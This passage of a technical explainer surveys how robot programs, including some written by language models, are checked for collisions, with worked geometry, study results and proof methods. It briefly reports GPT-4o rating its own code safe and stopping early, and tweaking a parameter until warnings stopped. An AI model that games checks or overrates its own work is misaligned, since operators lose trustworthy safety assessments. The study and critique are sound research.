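g_x = max(0, A_xmin − B_xmax, B_xmin − A_xmax)

and g_y has the same form. The distance between the boxes is √(g_x² + g_y²). Each box contains its body, so the bodies are at least as far apart as the boxes. If the boxes are apart, the gripper does not touch the object at that moment.

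The test's simplicity leads to false alarms when a body lies at an angle. For example, a bar 200 mm long and 20 mm wide, centred on (0,0) and tilted by 45 degrees, has a square box with sides of (200 + 20)/√2 ≈ 156 mm, about six times the area of the bar. A square object 40 mm across, centred on (50, −50), lies entirely inside this box, so the test reports a collision, although the object's nearest corner is 32 mm from the bar. If the whole scene were turned by 45 degrees, the bar would lie along an axis and the same test would report no collision.

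LaValle (2020) compares several enclosing shapes in *Hierarchical Methods* and explains that tighter ones usually take more computation to test. A box that turns with the body would fit the bar exactly. Another solution is to keep the simple boxes and split the body wherever they overlap. Here one split is enough, because each half of the bar gets a box 85 mm across and neither box touches the object. The test can continue down to the individual triangles of a 3D model, but most pairs of bodies are far enough apart to need only the first comparison.

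The box around the gripper does not cover the rest of the arm, so the collision critic can miss collisions there. Suppose an arm has two 300 mm links, with its shoulder at (0,0), its elbow pointing up at (200,224), and its gripper at (400,0). A shelf 200 mm above the gripper's height, running from X150 to X250, would cut through the upper arm. The critic would still return OK because the gripper is at least 150 mm from the shelf.

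Sampling can also miss a collision that happens between samples, as in the earlier example of the cutter and the pin. LaValle (2020), in *Checking a Path Segment*, writes that programmers often choose the spacing of the samples by experiment. They can instead calculate how far the body can move between samples. No point on a turning body moves further than r|Δθ|, where r is the distance from the axis to the body's furthest point and Δθ is the angle in radians. If a joint turns by 0.1 radians between samples, a gripper finger 500 mm from its axis moves about 50 mm, so a clearance of more than 50 mm at the first sample rules out a collision before the next one. Proofs that an arm's whole path is free of collisions use such bounds.

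### From a warning to a repaired program

The user chooses which critics to run and sees their findings beside a simulation. A Fix button sends a finding to GPT-4o, which rewrites the program. For excessive speed, the message suggests slowing the arm and notes that the program may then take longer. The software stores earlier requests, programs and findings so the model can refine its code instead of starting again.

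Kim and colleagues tested whether the critics need to be separate from the language model. In one version, GPT-4o reviewed its own code against rules in the prompt. In the other, the critics examined the motion and returned their findings. Over three tasks, programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 with self-review and 7.7 with external critics, although the two versions tied on one task. With self-review, GPT-4o missed collisions that the critics could detect, and it stopped after two or three attempts because it rated its program safe. The version with external critics used all five permitted attempts, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

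Neither version reliably removed pinch points, partly because the ready-made commands gave the model few ways to change the motion. When the problem was speed, the model kept adjusting one parameter until the warnings stopped.

The user study involved 18 people aged 19 to 68. One group had the critics, and the other used the same interface without them. Everyone had ten minutes for each of three tasks. The critics then scored each program, giving two points for OK, one for a Warning and none for an Error:

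| Task | With critics | Without critics | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling objects | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting apples | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the critics had no effect. So the first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the third could be.

However, the critics that helped one group also did the scoring. The result shows that people can pass more of the critics' checks when they see the findings, but not that the robot became safer. The total also weights all hazards equally. A program whose only fault is driving the gripper through a box scores 8, while a program with five mild warnings scores 5. A score of 7 means that at least two critics found a problem, so many programs still had unresolved findings even in the group with critics. The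 score doesn't measure whether the robot completed the task.

One participant thought joint speed was unimportant because the robot would probably work behind a barrier. Another admitted pressing the Fix buttons without studying the results. A third felt "stuck trying not to hit the object" when the obvious solution was to move above it. Lee's feedback for G-code has the same weakness, since it gives the model a forbidden box but not the heights that are clear. Problems with the real gripper kept participants from seeing their tasks fully carried out, so the evidence comes mainly from simulation.

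### A small language for a household robot

VeBot addresses a different situation, in which a robot on wheels has to find its way around a home and use an arm to pick things up. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, have the language model write in a small robot control language, RCL, instead of Python. A program to fetch a bottle might look like this:

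```
slam;
goto 1, 4, 90;
list = get_objects;
if "bottle" in list:
    grasp "bottle";
goto 3, 2, 0;
```

The first command starts the software that builds a map and locates the robot on it. The goto command takes two coordinates and a heading, and get_objects returns the objects the camera has detected.

A compiler, which translates code into another form, first checks the text in three steps. The lexical check divides it into words, numbers and symbols, and rejects anything else, such as a number with two decimal points. The syntactic check rejects invalid commands, such as "goto 1, 4", which is missing the heading. The semantic check ensures that the program defines every variable before using it and keeps every parameter within its range. It also enforces some rules on the order of actions, for example that slam must come before goto. The compiler continues after an error, so a single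 message to the model can list several faults with their line numbers and causes.

If the program passes, the compiler converts it into a control-flow graph. Each node is a series of instructions that run one after another, and the arrows between nodes show which series may run next. In the example, the first node ends with the check for a bottle in the list. One arrow leads from there to the grasp command and another directly to the last goto.

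The restricted language makes checking easier because each command has a fixed meaning. To check "forward 3", the software only has to confirm that the free space ahead is at least as long as the commanded distance. In Python, the same movement could come from a library call or depend on a number that the program downloads, and no checker can work out the effect of arbitrary code in every case. *SPA* (2026) describes a planning language for software agents that excludes arbitrary computation so that a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. A small, uniform set of steps also helps the language model write valid plans.

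RCL is less strict because it includes loops and arithmetic. A loop such as "while x < 2: forward x;" may run many times or never end, so the compiler cannot always list the robot's movements in advance.

Checking only a program's language does not prevent collisions. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar set of commands, with a compiler that checks their syntax and translates them into Python. Such a compiler can ensure that "forward" never moves the robot backward, but it would still accept "forward 3" if there were a wall 2 m ahead.

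### Why part of the check has to wait

VeBot compares each instruction with a map before the robot executes it. The map is a grid of cells that are free, contain obstacles, or are unknown because the robot hasn't observed them yet. VeBot postpones decisions about moves into unknown cells until the robot has seen more, because treating those cells as obstacles would rule out nearly every trip to another room, while treating them as free would allow moves into furniture.

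The check follows the control-flow graph from its start. If an instruction is safe on the current map, the software adds it to an approved list, updates the robot's expected position, and checks the next instruction from there. If the instruction would cause a collision, the software stops and sends an error to the language model. If the instruction leads into unknown cells, the software replaces it with a move to the nearest point the robot can reach on the known map. The robot then carries out the approved list and extends the map, and the software resumes the check.

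Suppose (1,4) in the example is in a room the robot hasn't seen. The software approves `slam`, sends the robot as close to (1,4) as the map allows, and then checks the `goto` command again. Later it has to pause at the `if` statement, because the list's contents depend on what the camera detects. If the robot finds the bottle and picks it up, but a chair now blocks (3,2), the check rejects the last line. The language model then has to write a new ending while the robot is holding the bottle.

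A drawback of this approach is that the robot starts to move before the software has checked the whole program. That is usually acceptable in a home, where the robot can stop and wait for a better instruction. On a milling machine, stopping halfway could ruin the part, but the operator can supply a complete description of the workspace in advance, so there is less need to wait.

### VeBot's results

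Nie and colleagues compared VeBot with three methods in which the language model writes Python. Code as Policies (CAP) runs the code without checks. CAP+ returns Python's own error messages to the model. ProgPrompt does the same and also has the model include tests of the robot's surroundings in its code. Each method with feedback allowed up to five repairs.

On 35 simulated tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five language models. None of the other methods reached 60%. The team also ran 15 tasks on a real robot in a single room:

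| Language model | CAP | CAP+ | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 20% | 33% | 33% | 80% |
| Qwen-14B | 27% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33% | 40% | 47% | 87% |
| Qwen-32B | 33% | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 47% | 53% | 93% |

With VeBot, the gap between the smallest model and GPT-4o is only two tasks out of 15. A model that can run on a local computer may therefore be good enough for these jobs if the checker gives it precise feedback.

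The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from preventing collisions. VeBot differs from the other methods in its language, its error messages and its use of the map, and Nie and colleagues did not test these parts separately. Testing VeBot without the map check would have separated the effect of the map from that of the simpler language. The real robot also operated in a single room, so it had little need to explore unknown space.

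Success means that the program ran without errors or failures within the five repairs. A program that only makes the robot reply "all right" when a user says "I am thirsty" would count as a success. The reported rates therefore don't measure how often users got what they asked for.

### What "verified" means in each system

A program passes RoboCritics when the selected critics find no fault in its simulated motion. The critics check the whole motion before the arm starts, so they can catch a bad final move before the arm makes its first. But they use a fixed description of the scene, so if someone moves a bottle after the file is written, the critics still test its old position.

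VeBot approves only the next segment of the program, based on the current map. If someone puts a chair in the robot's way before the next segment starts and the robot's sensors detect it, the next check can reject the move. If the chair appears while a segment is running, the earlier approval doesn't account for it, and Nie and colleagues leave rechecking after such unexpected changes to future work.

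Kim and colleagues describe RoboCritics' collision test in enough detail to show that it omits the elbow. RoboCritics is not sound, because it can accept a program that causes a collision at the elbow or between samples. Nie and colleagues require that a movement cause no collision, but they don't explain the geometric test VeBot uses to decide this, so readers can't judge whether it covers the whole arm or every moment of a move. They also give no proof that VeBot is sound.

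### A kitchen robot that checks every trajectory

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, Imperial College London, August 2026) tests a stricter arrangement on a UFactory 850 arm. Claude Sonnet 4 interprets requests such as "pour the water into the cup on the right", but cannot specify positions or paths. It can only call tools such as pick and place, naming an object and setting a few parameters. The software rejects a call if the object isn't in the scene or a parameter is outside its fixed limits.

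A camera locates the objects, and the software represents each one as a cylinder of a preset size. The planning library MoveIt then searches for a motion that the joints can perform without a collision. The software replays the complete motion in its model of the scene and sends it to the arm only if the path is continuous, within reach and free of collisions with the modelled objects. This check covers the arm's links as well as its gripper.

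How reliably a MoveIt check finds collisions depends on its settings. MoveIt's *OMPL Planner*, a guide to an older version, describes a setting that limits how far the robot may move between tested positions. A value of 0.01 allows a hundredth of the range of possible positions. For a single joint that turns through 360 degrees, this is 3.6 degrees, which moves a point 800 mm from the joint by about 50 mm. According to the guide, the planner misses collisions around small or narrow objects if the value is too high. MoveIt's *Integrating Bullet for Collision Detection* (2020) describes a later option that computes the volume swept between tested positions.

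Hong and colleagues ran each of four pouring tasks ten times. They compared the full system with a hand-written script and with a version in which the language model chose the order of the steps itself:

| Task | Full system | Hand-written script | Model chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% |
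| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% |

The script did better by one trial on the easiest task but failed nine times out of ten in the cluttered scene. The version in which the model chose the order of the steps had the same collision check as the full system, so its lower scores reflect that order rather than weaker checking. Hong and colleagues did not test a version without the check, and they report completed tasks rather than collisions, so their results cannot show how many collisions the check prevented.

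A robot that checks every motion must be able to retry to be of much use, even though its failures need not damage anything. When Hong and colleagues turned off retries, average success fell from 72.5% to 25%. Many failures were temporary, as when the planner found too little clearance for one grasp but could have found another. Removing the safe pose that the arm returned to between risky steps reduced success to 40%.

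In another test, the arm had to move fruit into a bowl and succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, it hit something while reaching for the fruit, even though the software had checked the motion. The camera system had located an object near the edge of its view incorrectly, so the check found a clear path where there was an obstacle.

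## Proving that a robot arm's whole path is clear

RoboCritics checks a robot arm at separate positions along its path. Such checks can prove that the whole path is clear only if the software also calculates the farthest the arm could move between those positions. Researchers at MIT instead express the absence of a collision as an algebraic formula, which a small program can check without repeating the search that found it.

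### Closing the gap between samples

Suppose an arm is 20 mm from the nearest obstacle and no point on it moves faster than 250 mm/s. It cannot touch anything for 20/250 = 0.08 s, so the checker can skip ahead that far and measure the clearance again. If the clearance is then 5 mm, the next step is only 0.02 s. Steps chosen this way leave no part of the path unchecked, but they become very short when the arm almost touches something.

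Measuring clearance at both ends of a step allows a longer step. *ART-TEB* (2025) describes a planner for wheeled robots that accepts a stretch of path if no point on the robot can move further than the sum of the clearances at the two ends. With 20 mm of clearance at each end, the stretch can be almost 40 mm long, because a point that touched an obstacle on the way would have to travel at least 20 mm to reach the obstacle and at least another 20 mm to reach the end.

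For an arm with several joints, the speed limit is the sum of the speeds that each joint can add. Suppose the shoulder turns at 0.5 radians per second and is 600 mm from the furthest point of the gripper, while the elbow turns at 0.4 radians per second and is 350 mm from that point. Then no point of the gripper moves faster than 0.5 × 600 + 0.4 × 350 = 440 mm/s.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LARC*, use this bound to check motions that a planner has already produced. Their software encloses each link in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, placed where the link will be halfway through a time interval. It enlarges the capsule by the distance the link could move in half the interval. For the gripper above and an interval of 0.1 s, that is 22 mm. If every enlarged capsule is more than 10 mm from all obstacles, the interval is clear. Otherwise the software halves the interval and tests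 each half, enlarging the gripper's capsule by only 11 mm. It rejects the motion if any interval still fails after nine halvings.

The team tested 160 simulated motions of a six-joint arm. Half came from a standard planner, and half went directly to the goal regardless of obstacles. A separate check of 158,051 sampled positions found collisions in 21 motions, and LARC accepted none of these. It accepted 112 of the other 139 and rejected 27. The rejection rate was higher for the planner's motions, at 22 out of 80. Some of these rejections may be correct, because the separate check looked only for contact, while LARC requires a clearance of 10 mm. A typical motion took 82 milliseconds to check. The proof covers fixed, box-shaped obstacles but not collisions between the arm's own links.

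In *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measure steps in joint movement instead of time. If the clearance is φ and the robot's parts approach each other by at most L metres per radian of joint movement, every set of joint angles within φ/L of the current one is also clear. For their cell with two arms and 14 joints, they set L to 6, so a clearance of 60 mm covers 0.01 radians. A typical path took about 200 measurements and less than half a second.

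They used this check on an existing planner that works with regions of joint angles. The planner assumes that these regions are free of collisions, but the software that builds them only tests random samples. Where the regions overlapped, 3.2% of the positions were in collision. Yet 18 of the planner's 29 paths for moving objects drove the arms into shelves, by up to 91 mm, and the planner reported success every time. The planner looks for the shortest path, and short paths run close to obstacles, where most of the errors are. A language model that keeps revising a program until it passes a sampled check could, for a similar reason, end up with a program whose collisions fall between the samples.

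### A plane between two bodies

The MIT method starts from a fact about convex bodies, which are bodies without dents or holes, such as boxes and cylinders. Two of them are apart exactly when a flat plane fits between them. Amice, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and Optimizing Certified, Collision-Free Regions in Configuration Space for Robot Manipulators*, describe the plane by a direction a and a number b. For every corner v of one body and every corner w of the other, they require

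a·v + b ≥ 1 and a·w + b ≤ −1

Testing the corners is enough, because the rest of each body lies between them. If every corner passes, the bodies are at least 2/|a| apart. For example, if one box ends at X40 and the other begins at X60, the plane X50 separates them, with a = (0.1, 0, 0) and b = −5. For a point p on each facing side, a·p + b is 1 at X60 and −1 at X40, and 2/0.1 gives the correct gap of 20 mm.

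When an arm reaches around a shelf, there may be no fixed plane that separates the two for the whole motion. The method therefore lets the plane move by making a and b functions of the arm's position. The software has to find one formula that keeps the plane between the arm and the shelf throughout the motion.

### From joint angles to squares

The position of a corner depends on the sines and cosines of the joint angles, which are awkward to reason about over a whole range. Substituting s = tan(θ/2) for each angle θ turns them into fractions of polynomials:

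cos θ = (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), sin θ = 2s/(1 + s²)

This works for every angle strictly between −180 and 180 degrees.

Take an arm with a single link of length 1 that turns about the origin, and an obstacle that fills everything beyond x = 1.1. The tip is at x = cos θ, so it is clear if (1 − s²)/(1 + s²) is less than 1.1. Since 1 + s² is always positive, multiplying by it doesn't change the direction of the inequality. The tip is therefore clear if this expression is positive:

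1.1(1 + s²) − (1 − s²) = 0.1 + 2.1s²

A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0.1 for every s. Writing it as the sum of squares (√0.1)² + (√2.1 s)² proves that the tip never reaches the obstacle.

If the obstacle begins at x = 0.9 instead, the expression becomes 1.9s² − 0.1. This is negative at s = 0, where the arm points straight at the obstacle and the tip would be inside it. But a path that avoids this position can still be safe. Suppose s goes from 0.5 to 1, which takes the arm from about 53 to 90 degrees. Then

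1.9s² − 0.1 = 5.7(s − 0.5)² + 0.375 + 3.8(s − 0.5)(1 − s)

The last term cannot be negative when s is between 0.5 and 1, and the other two terms are never negative, so the whole path is clear.

A classical theorem says that every polynomial in one variable that is never negative on an interval can be written in this way, and it limits the degree of the squares. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, Werner and Tedrake, 2023) applies this theorem to motion along a fixed path, where the position of every corner depends on a single variable, the progress along the path. Each corner gives one polynomial, whose degree rises with the number of joints that move the corner. A semidefinite programming solver, a standard kind of optimisation software, searches for the plane and the squares together. It does this separately for each pair of bodies that could collide, including two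 links of the same robot.

### Experiments with one and two arms

The 2022 method certified whole regions of joint positions, so its polynomials had one variable for each joint. Certifying a single path is much faster:

| Robot | What the software certified | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, 7 joints | A region | 54 s for the largest search |
| Two arms, 12 joints | A region | 105 minutes for the largest search |
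| One arm, 7 joints | A path of 30 curved pieces | 9.0 s in total |
| Two arms, 12 joints | A path of straight pieces | 1.2 s in total |

All four tests used KUKA iiwa arms. In the last one, two arms reached into a shelf, and 246 pairs of bodies could collide. The planner grew a tree of 105 short movements until a branch reached the goal, sampling 100 intermediate points on each movement. The solver certified 31 of the movements as collision-free. The team then sampled 100,000 points on each of the other 74 and found collisions in 72, so the planner's coarser sampling appears to have missed collisions in most of those movements. Running the certification on the whole tree took 31.5 seconds.

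In the other path test, the team compared two paths that were never more than 20 mm apart. The solver certified all 30 pieces of the first path and 28 pieces of the second. The remaining two pieces clipped the shelves.

In *Certified Polyhedral Decompositions of Collision-Free Configuration Space*, Dai, Amice and colleagues (2023) extended the region method to spheres, capsules and cylinders. One of their certified regions included a position in which two UR3e arms were 0.3 mm apart, so the method doesn't need wide clearances.

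Certified regions have been less useful for planning. In a test on a robot with two joints, Xie and Alanwar found no collisions in 3,995 samples from such regions. But the regions took 17 times as long to generate as ordinary ones and covered 33% of the free space, compared with 83% for ordinary regions. They were also too disconnected for the planner to find a path for any of 30 requests. Certifying a path after a planner has chosen it avoids this problem.

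*Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about where things are. It uses sums of squares to check, before an arm moves, that the probability of a collision stays below a chosen limit.

### Checking a certificate without trusting the solver

Finding a certificate can take a large search, but checking it takes only arithmetic. For the obstacle at x = 0.9, a checker multiplies out the right-hand side, compares it with 1.9s² − 0.1, and confirms that 5.7, 0.375 and 3.8 are not negative. The solver doesn't need to be trusted, because any invalid certificate it produces will fail the check.

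The checker must still confirm that every pair of bodies has a certificate for every piece of the path. It must also compute the polynomials itself from the robot's dimensions, because otherwise a correct certificate may describe the wrong robot. A misprint in the 2023 paper on paths would cause this error. The paper defines the substitution with the sine as 2s²/(1 + s²), which places an arm at −90 degrees pointing up instead of down. The formulas later in the paper are correct.

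Rounding is a more common problem, because most solvers work with a limited number of digits. Suppose a solver returns squares that add up to 0.1000002 + 2.0999999s² for the first example. An exact checker would reject this because it doesn't equal 0.1 + 2.1s². The error is harmless here, because the true polynomial is at most 0.0000002 lower than this sum and the margin is 0.1. But if the obstacle began at exactly x = 1, the polynomial would be 2s². This is zero at s = 0, where the tip touches the obstacle, so there would be no margin for error.

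*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) says that ordinary numerical solvers inevitably lead to such unsoundness unless a further step deals with it. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) describes one remedy, which is to convert the solver's numbers into fractions and adjust them until the two sides agree exactly. It notes that this may fail when the problem has no margin. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013) uses the proof assistant Coq to check the resulting fractions.

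A path has only one variable, which makes it easier to handle with exact arithmetic. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) mentions direct algorithms that produce exact certificates for polynomials in one variable. For bodies with flat faces, a checker could therefore keep only the solver's plane, round its coefficients to fractions, and prove from scratch that the resulting polynomials are not negative.

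Amice, Werner and Tedrake call their certificates exact, but they rely on the numerical solver Mosek and do not describe an exact check of its output. Their method allows the certificates to be checked independently, but their experiments don't demonstrate such a check.

### When the solver finds no certificate

If the search fails, the path may still be safe, because the user limits how complicated the plane's formula can be, and a simple formula may not follow the motion closely enough. Dai and colleagues prove that every collision-free region has a certificate if the polynomials have a high enough degree, but nobody knows in advance what degree a given case needs. In the test with two arms, two movements remained undecided because the solver found no certificate for them and 100,000 samples revealed no collision.

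A checker therefore needs three possible answers: "safe", "collides" and "undecided". More computation can shrink the undecided part. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) describes a method that divides space into small boxes and bounds the distance from each box to the hand of a three-link arm during a motion. After 5.3 seconds, 9.2% of the area was undecided. A finer division reduced this to 0.8% but took 291 seconds.

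A program should run only if the checker answers "safe". Otherwise, a language model repairing the program needs to know whether the checker confirmed a collision or could not decide. A confirmed collision comes with joint angles at which two bodies overlap, so the motion has to change. An undecided path may only need a longer search or a few more millimetres of clearance. A task may be possible even when a planner returns no path for it. Xie and Alanwar's planner returned no path for 14 of the 29 tasks, but other planners found certified paths for 13 of those.

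### What a generated program has to supply

The MIT researchers developed their method for motion planners, which produce explicit paths for the joints. A command such as move_to(x,y,z) doesn't specify a joint path, so the checker has to verify the path that a solver or planner computes from the command. The robot must then follow exactly that path, because the proof no longer applies if the controller computes a new route to the same point.

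Even a straight joint movement can cause a mismatch, because a straight line in s is not a straight line in the angles. Suppose one joint turns from 0 to 90 degrees while another turns from 0 to 30. When the first joint reaches 53.1 degrees, the second is at about 15.3 degrees on the certified path, but at 17.7 degrees if the controller moves both joints in proportion. At 800 mm from the second joint, this puts the arm about 34 mm off the certified path, which is more than the distance between the safe and unsafe paths in the KUKA test. Amice and colleagues say that the distortion is minor over the limited range of many industrial arms, but a proof needs a bound on it. The checker could calculate that bound and enlarge the bodies to allow for it, or the controller could follow the certified path.

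The checker also needs every body described as a set of convex parts. A shelf splits easily into boards. A bowl is harder, because a single convex body around it would fill in the hollow, and the checker would then reject every path that lowers fruit into the bowl. The checker also has to allow intended contact, such as a gripper holding a bottle. No plane can separate the two, so it has to treat the bottle as part of the gripper after the grasp.

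If the program branches on what a camera sees, the checker has to either certify every branch in advance or check each movement after the program selects a branch. VeBot's map check already works the second way.

No published system appears to use sum-of-squares certificates on programs written by a language model. The closest candidate is Hong and colleagues' kitchen robot, in which the language model only chooses actions and MoveIt plans the joint movements. LARC accepts any plan that lists joint positions and speeds, and Feng and colleagues generated their test motions with MoveIt, so adding LARC to the kitchen robot would require no change to the language model. LARC would not have prevented the robot's collision near the edge of the camera's view, because the obstacle was in the wrong place in the model of the scene. MIT AeroAstro's article about the MIT work, *Method rapidly verifies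 that a robot will avoid collisions*, also makes its claim of "100 percent accuracy" conditional on the model showing obstacles in the right places.

The method also covers sliding axes, which need no substitution because their positions are already polynomials. It could therefore check a milling machine's tool holder against the clamps. The stock would be harder to check because its shape changes with every cut and is rarely convex.

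### Reachability analysis for robots commanded by language models

Researchers have combined a language model with a related kind of proof, called reachability analysis, for wheeled robots. It calculates every position a robot could be in after a series of commands, allowing for errors. Suppose a robot starts within 10 mm of position 0 and receives two commands to move 100 mm, each with an error of up to 5 mm. After the first command it is between 85 and 115 mm, and after the second between 180 and 220 mm. If there is a wall at 210 mm, the plan fails the check, although without errors the robot would stop 10 mm short of the wall.

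In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues had GPT-4o steer a simulated TurtleBot3 and a real JetRacer, a small car. GPT-4o received the robot's position, the distance to the goal and, for the TurtleBot3, laser measurements of its surroundings. It returned speeds and turning rates for the next three to five time steps. Their software calculated the positions the robot could reach from 600 steps of motion recorded beforehand in an empty space, so it needed no equations for the robot's behaviour. If these positions overlapped an obstacle, the software adjusted the commands and checked them again.

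The safety proof relies on every approved plan ending with the robot stopped. If the software cannot make a new plan safe in time, the robot continues with the last approved one, so it still has a safe plan even if GPT-4o's reply is useless. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses all of them immediately, and that the recorded data are good enough to bound its errors.

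The analysis took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds per time step in the TurtleBot3 tests, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. GPT-4o could supply at most about 1.5 plans per second, so it was usually the slower part. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in these tests but don't give the number of runs.

Their calculation produces one set of positions for each time step and doesn't cover the movement between steps, so a thin obstacle could lie between two sets without touching either. Extending each set by the distance the robot can travel in one step would cover that movement, as LARC's enlarged capsules do for an arm.

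GPT-4o also gets no feedback when the software changes its commands, because each request starts afresh and omits the result of the check. It may therefore propose the same unsafe move repeatedly, and the robot could stay safe without ever reaching its goal. Hafez and colleagues leave such feedback for future work.

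## Several machines sharing one workspace

In the MIT test with two arms, one planner moved both, so the software could predict where each arm would be as the other passed. That information isn't available when machines run separate programs. Suppose one arm crosses the middle of a cell between seconds 3 and 5, and another crosses between seconds 6 and 8. If the operator halves the first arm's speed, it crosses between seconds 6 and 10, and the two can collide although neither program has changed. A more robust approach is to restrict which machine may occupy each area, so that the proof doesn't depend on timing.

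### Zones and handovers

Lee extends the spatial heap with concurrent separation logic, which covers programs that run at the same time. Each machine owns a zone, a set of voxels that no other machine may use. A handover zone has no owner until a machine claims it. Whenever it has no owner, all its voxels must be empty, a condition called the zone's invariant.

The parallel rule covers machines that stay in their own zones:

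from {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, infer {P₁ * P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂}

The sign ∥ means the programs run at the same time, at any relative speed. The star requires P₁ and P₂ to describe separate voxels. So if each program is safe using only its own voxels, the pair is safe too. The rule ignores time, so it rejects two programs even if their tools pass through the same voxel an hour apart, unless that voxel is in a shared zone.

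For a shared zone with invariant I, the critical-region rule is:

from {P * I} C {Q * I}, infer {P} with zone do C {Q}

While the machine runs C, it owns the shared voxels as well as its own. It must restore the invariant by the end of C.

Suppose tool A owns voxels 0 to 19, tool B owns voxels 40 to 59, and the handover zone lies between them. Each tool is one voxel wide. A starts at 10 and B at 50:

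```
A:  with zone do        B:  with zone do
      G01 X30                 G01 X30
      G00 X10                 G00 X50
```

Lee gives A's program, in which the tool drops off a workpiece at X30. The proof goes as follows:

1. Before the block, A owns voxels 0 to 19. It fills voxel 10, and the others are empty.
2. When A enters the block, it also receives voxels 20 to 39, which the invariant guarantees are empty.
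3. The move to X30 sweeps voxels 10 to 30. A owns them all, so the prover accepts the move. The invariant is now false, but no other machine may rely on it during the block.
4. The move back to X10 leaves voxels 20 to 39 empty. The invariant is true again, and A gives up the zone.
5. B can now claim the zone, and the same argument covers its program.

If A's program lacked the line G00 X10, the tool would still fill voxel 30 at the end and the proof would fail. The prover would also reject a version of B's program that moved to X30 without claiming the zone, because B doesn't own voxels 30 to 39.

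Each proof covers only one program, so if a language model rewrites A's program, the checker has to prove only that program again, as long as the zones and the invariant stay the same. The logic therefore saves substantial work here, unlike with a single machine.

However, the invariant doesn't fit the task. If A leaves a workpiece at X30, voxel 30 contains stock, so the zone isn't empty and the rule rejects the handover it is meant to allow. A better invariant would be that the zone is either empty or contains one workpiece in a known place. B would then have to wait until the workpiece is there. Lee borrows the block from the conditional critical region, a programming construct that normally includes such an entry condition, but the paper's version omits it.

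### Making the second machine wait

Lee writes that if B tries to enter while A holds the zone, B "will deterministically halt". This is true by definition in the logic. But standard G-code has no "with" command, and Lee doesn't explain how a controller would execute one. If the software that produces the final G-code drops the command, both tools can move to X30 at the same time, even though both proofs are valid.

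The real machines therefore need a lock, a signal that only one of them can hold at a time. Controllers read lines ahead of the motion, so they can release the lock too early. If A's controller releases it on reading the end of the block, half a second before the tool gets there, the tool may still have 250 mm to travel at 500 mm/s. A power cut can cause a similar error if the controllers restart with every lock free while a tool is still in the zone.

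### Safe but stuck

Suppose there are two shared zones, Left and Right, and each machine needs both of them to move a part:

```
A:  with Left do        B:  with Right do
      with Right do           with Left do
        move part               move part
```

If A claims Left just as B claims Right, each waits forever for the zone the other holds. This deadlock stops production without causing a collision.

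Both programs pass the check, because Lee's triples require the postcondition only of programs that finish, and a deadlocked program never does.

A standard way to prevent deadlock is to number the zones and let a machine claim only a zone with a higher number than any it already holds. A deadlock requires a circle of machines, each waiting for a zone that the next one holds. Under this rule, the zone numbers would have to rise at every step around the circle, which is impossible because the last step returns to the first zone. A checker can enforce the rule by checking the order of claims in each program against the zone numbers. However, B must then claim Left before it needs it, which keeps A out for longer.

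Preventing deadlock matters more for machines than for ordinary software. An operating system can cancel a stuck program and free its memory, but a robot arm still occupies the shared zone after its program stops. Someone has to move it out along a clear path.

### Single-use certificates

Fifteen years before Lee's paper, *Towards Language-Based Verification of Robot Behaviors* (Cowley and Taylor, 2011) applied a related logic, linear logic, to a robot that stacks notched blocks. In linear logic, a fact can be used up. Fetching a block uses up the certificate "gripper empty" and produces the certificate "gripper holds a block". Placing the block does the reverse. A program that fetches two blocks in a row fails the check because no "gripper empty" certificate is left for the second fetch.

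Before the robot places a block, the program also needs a proof that a flat plane separates the new block from every block already there. The proof assistant Coq checks each step. In the largest example, the robot uses 14 blocks to build two towers joined by bridges, and Coq's record of the scene contains 34 facts at the end.

Cowley and Taylor say that the method extends to four grippers if the program starts with four "gripper empty" certificates. That would prevent the program from picking up a fifth block while holding four, but not from driving two arms into each other, because the logic records the positions of the blocks but not the arms. The basic rules also have to be correct, and as printed, the rule for placing a block has no condition on the block's height, so a program could record a block in mid-air as lying on the table.

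### Temporal rules for robot programs

Python programs for robots often combine actions with sensor readings, so the order of events can differ from run to run. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) convert such programs into automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the sensor readings that make the program follow it. The software combines this diagram with a model of the surroundings in which any set of readings can follow any other. A model checker then explores every route and either confirms that a rule always holds or returns a route that breaks it.

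The rules use temporal logic, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". For a shared zone, one could require that whenever the zone is occupied, the robot does not enter at the next step:

G(occupied → X ¬enter)

Yang and colleagues used a rule of this form to stop a wheeled robot from driving when it sees a pedestrian. GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for a right turn, and one passed the model checker. The other failed because it stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again, when a second pedestrian could be in the way.

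Checking each robot separately isn't enough when two robots share a zone. Both may see that it is empty at the same step and enter at the next, and neither has broken the rule. To exclude this, the checker has to combine both automata and test a rule about the pair:

G ¬(A_in ∧ B_in)

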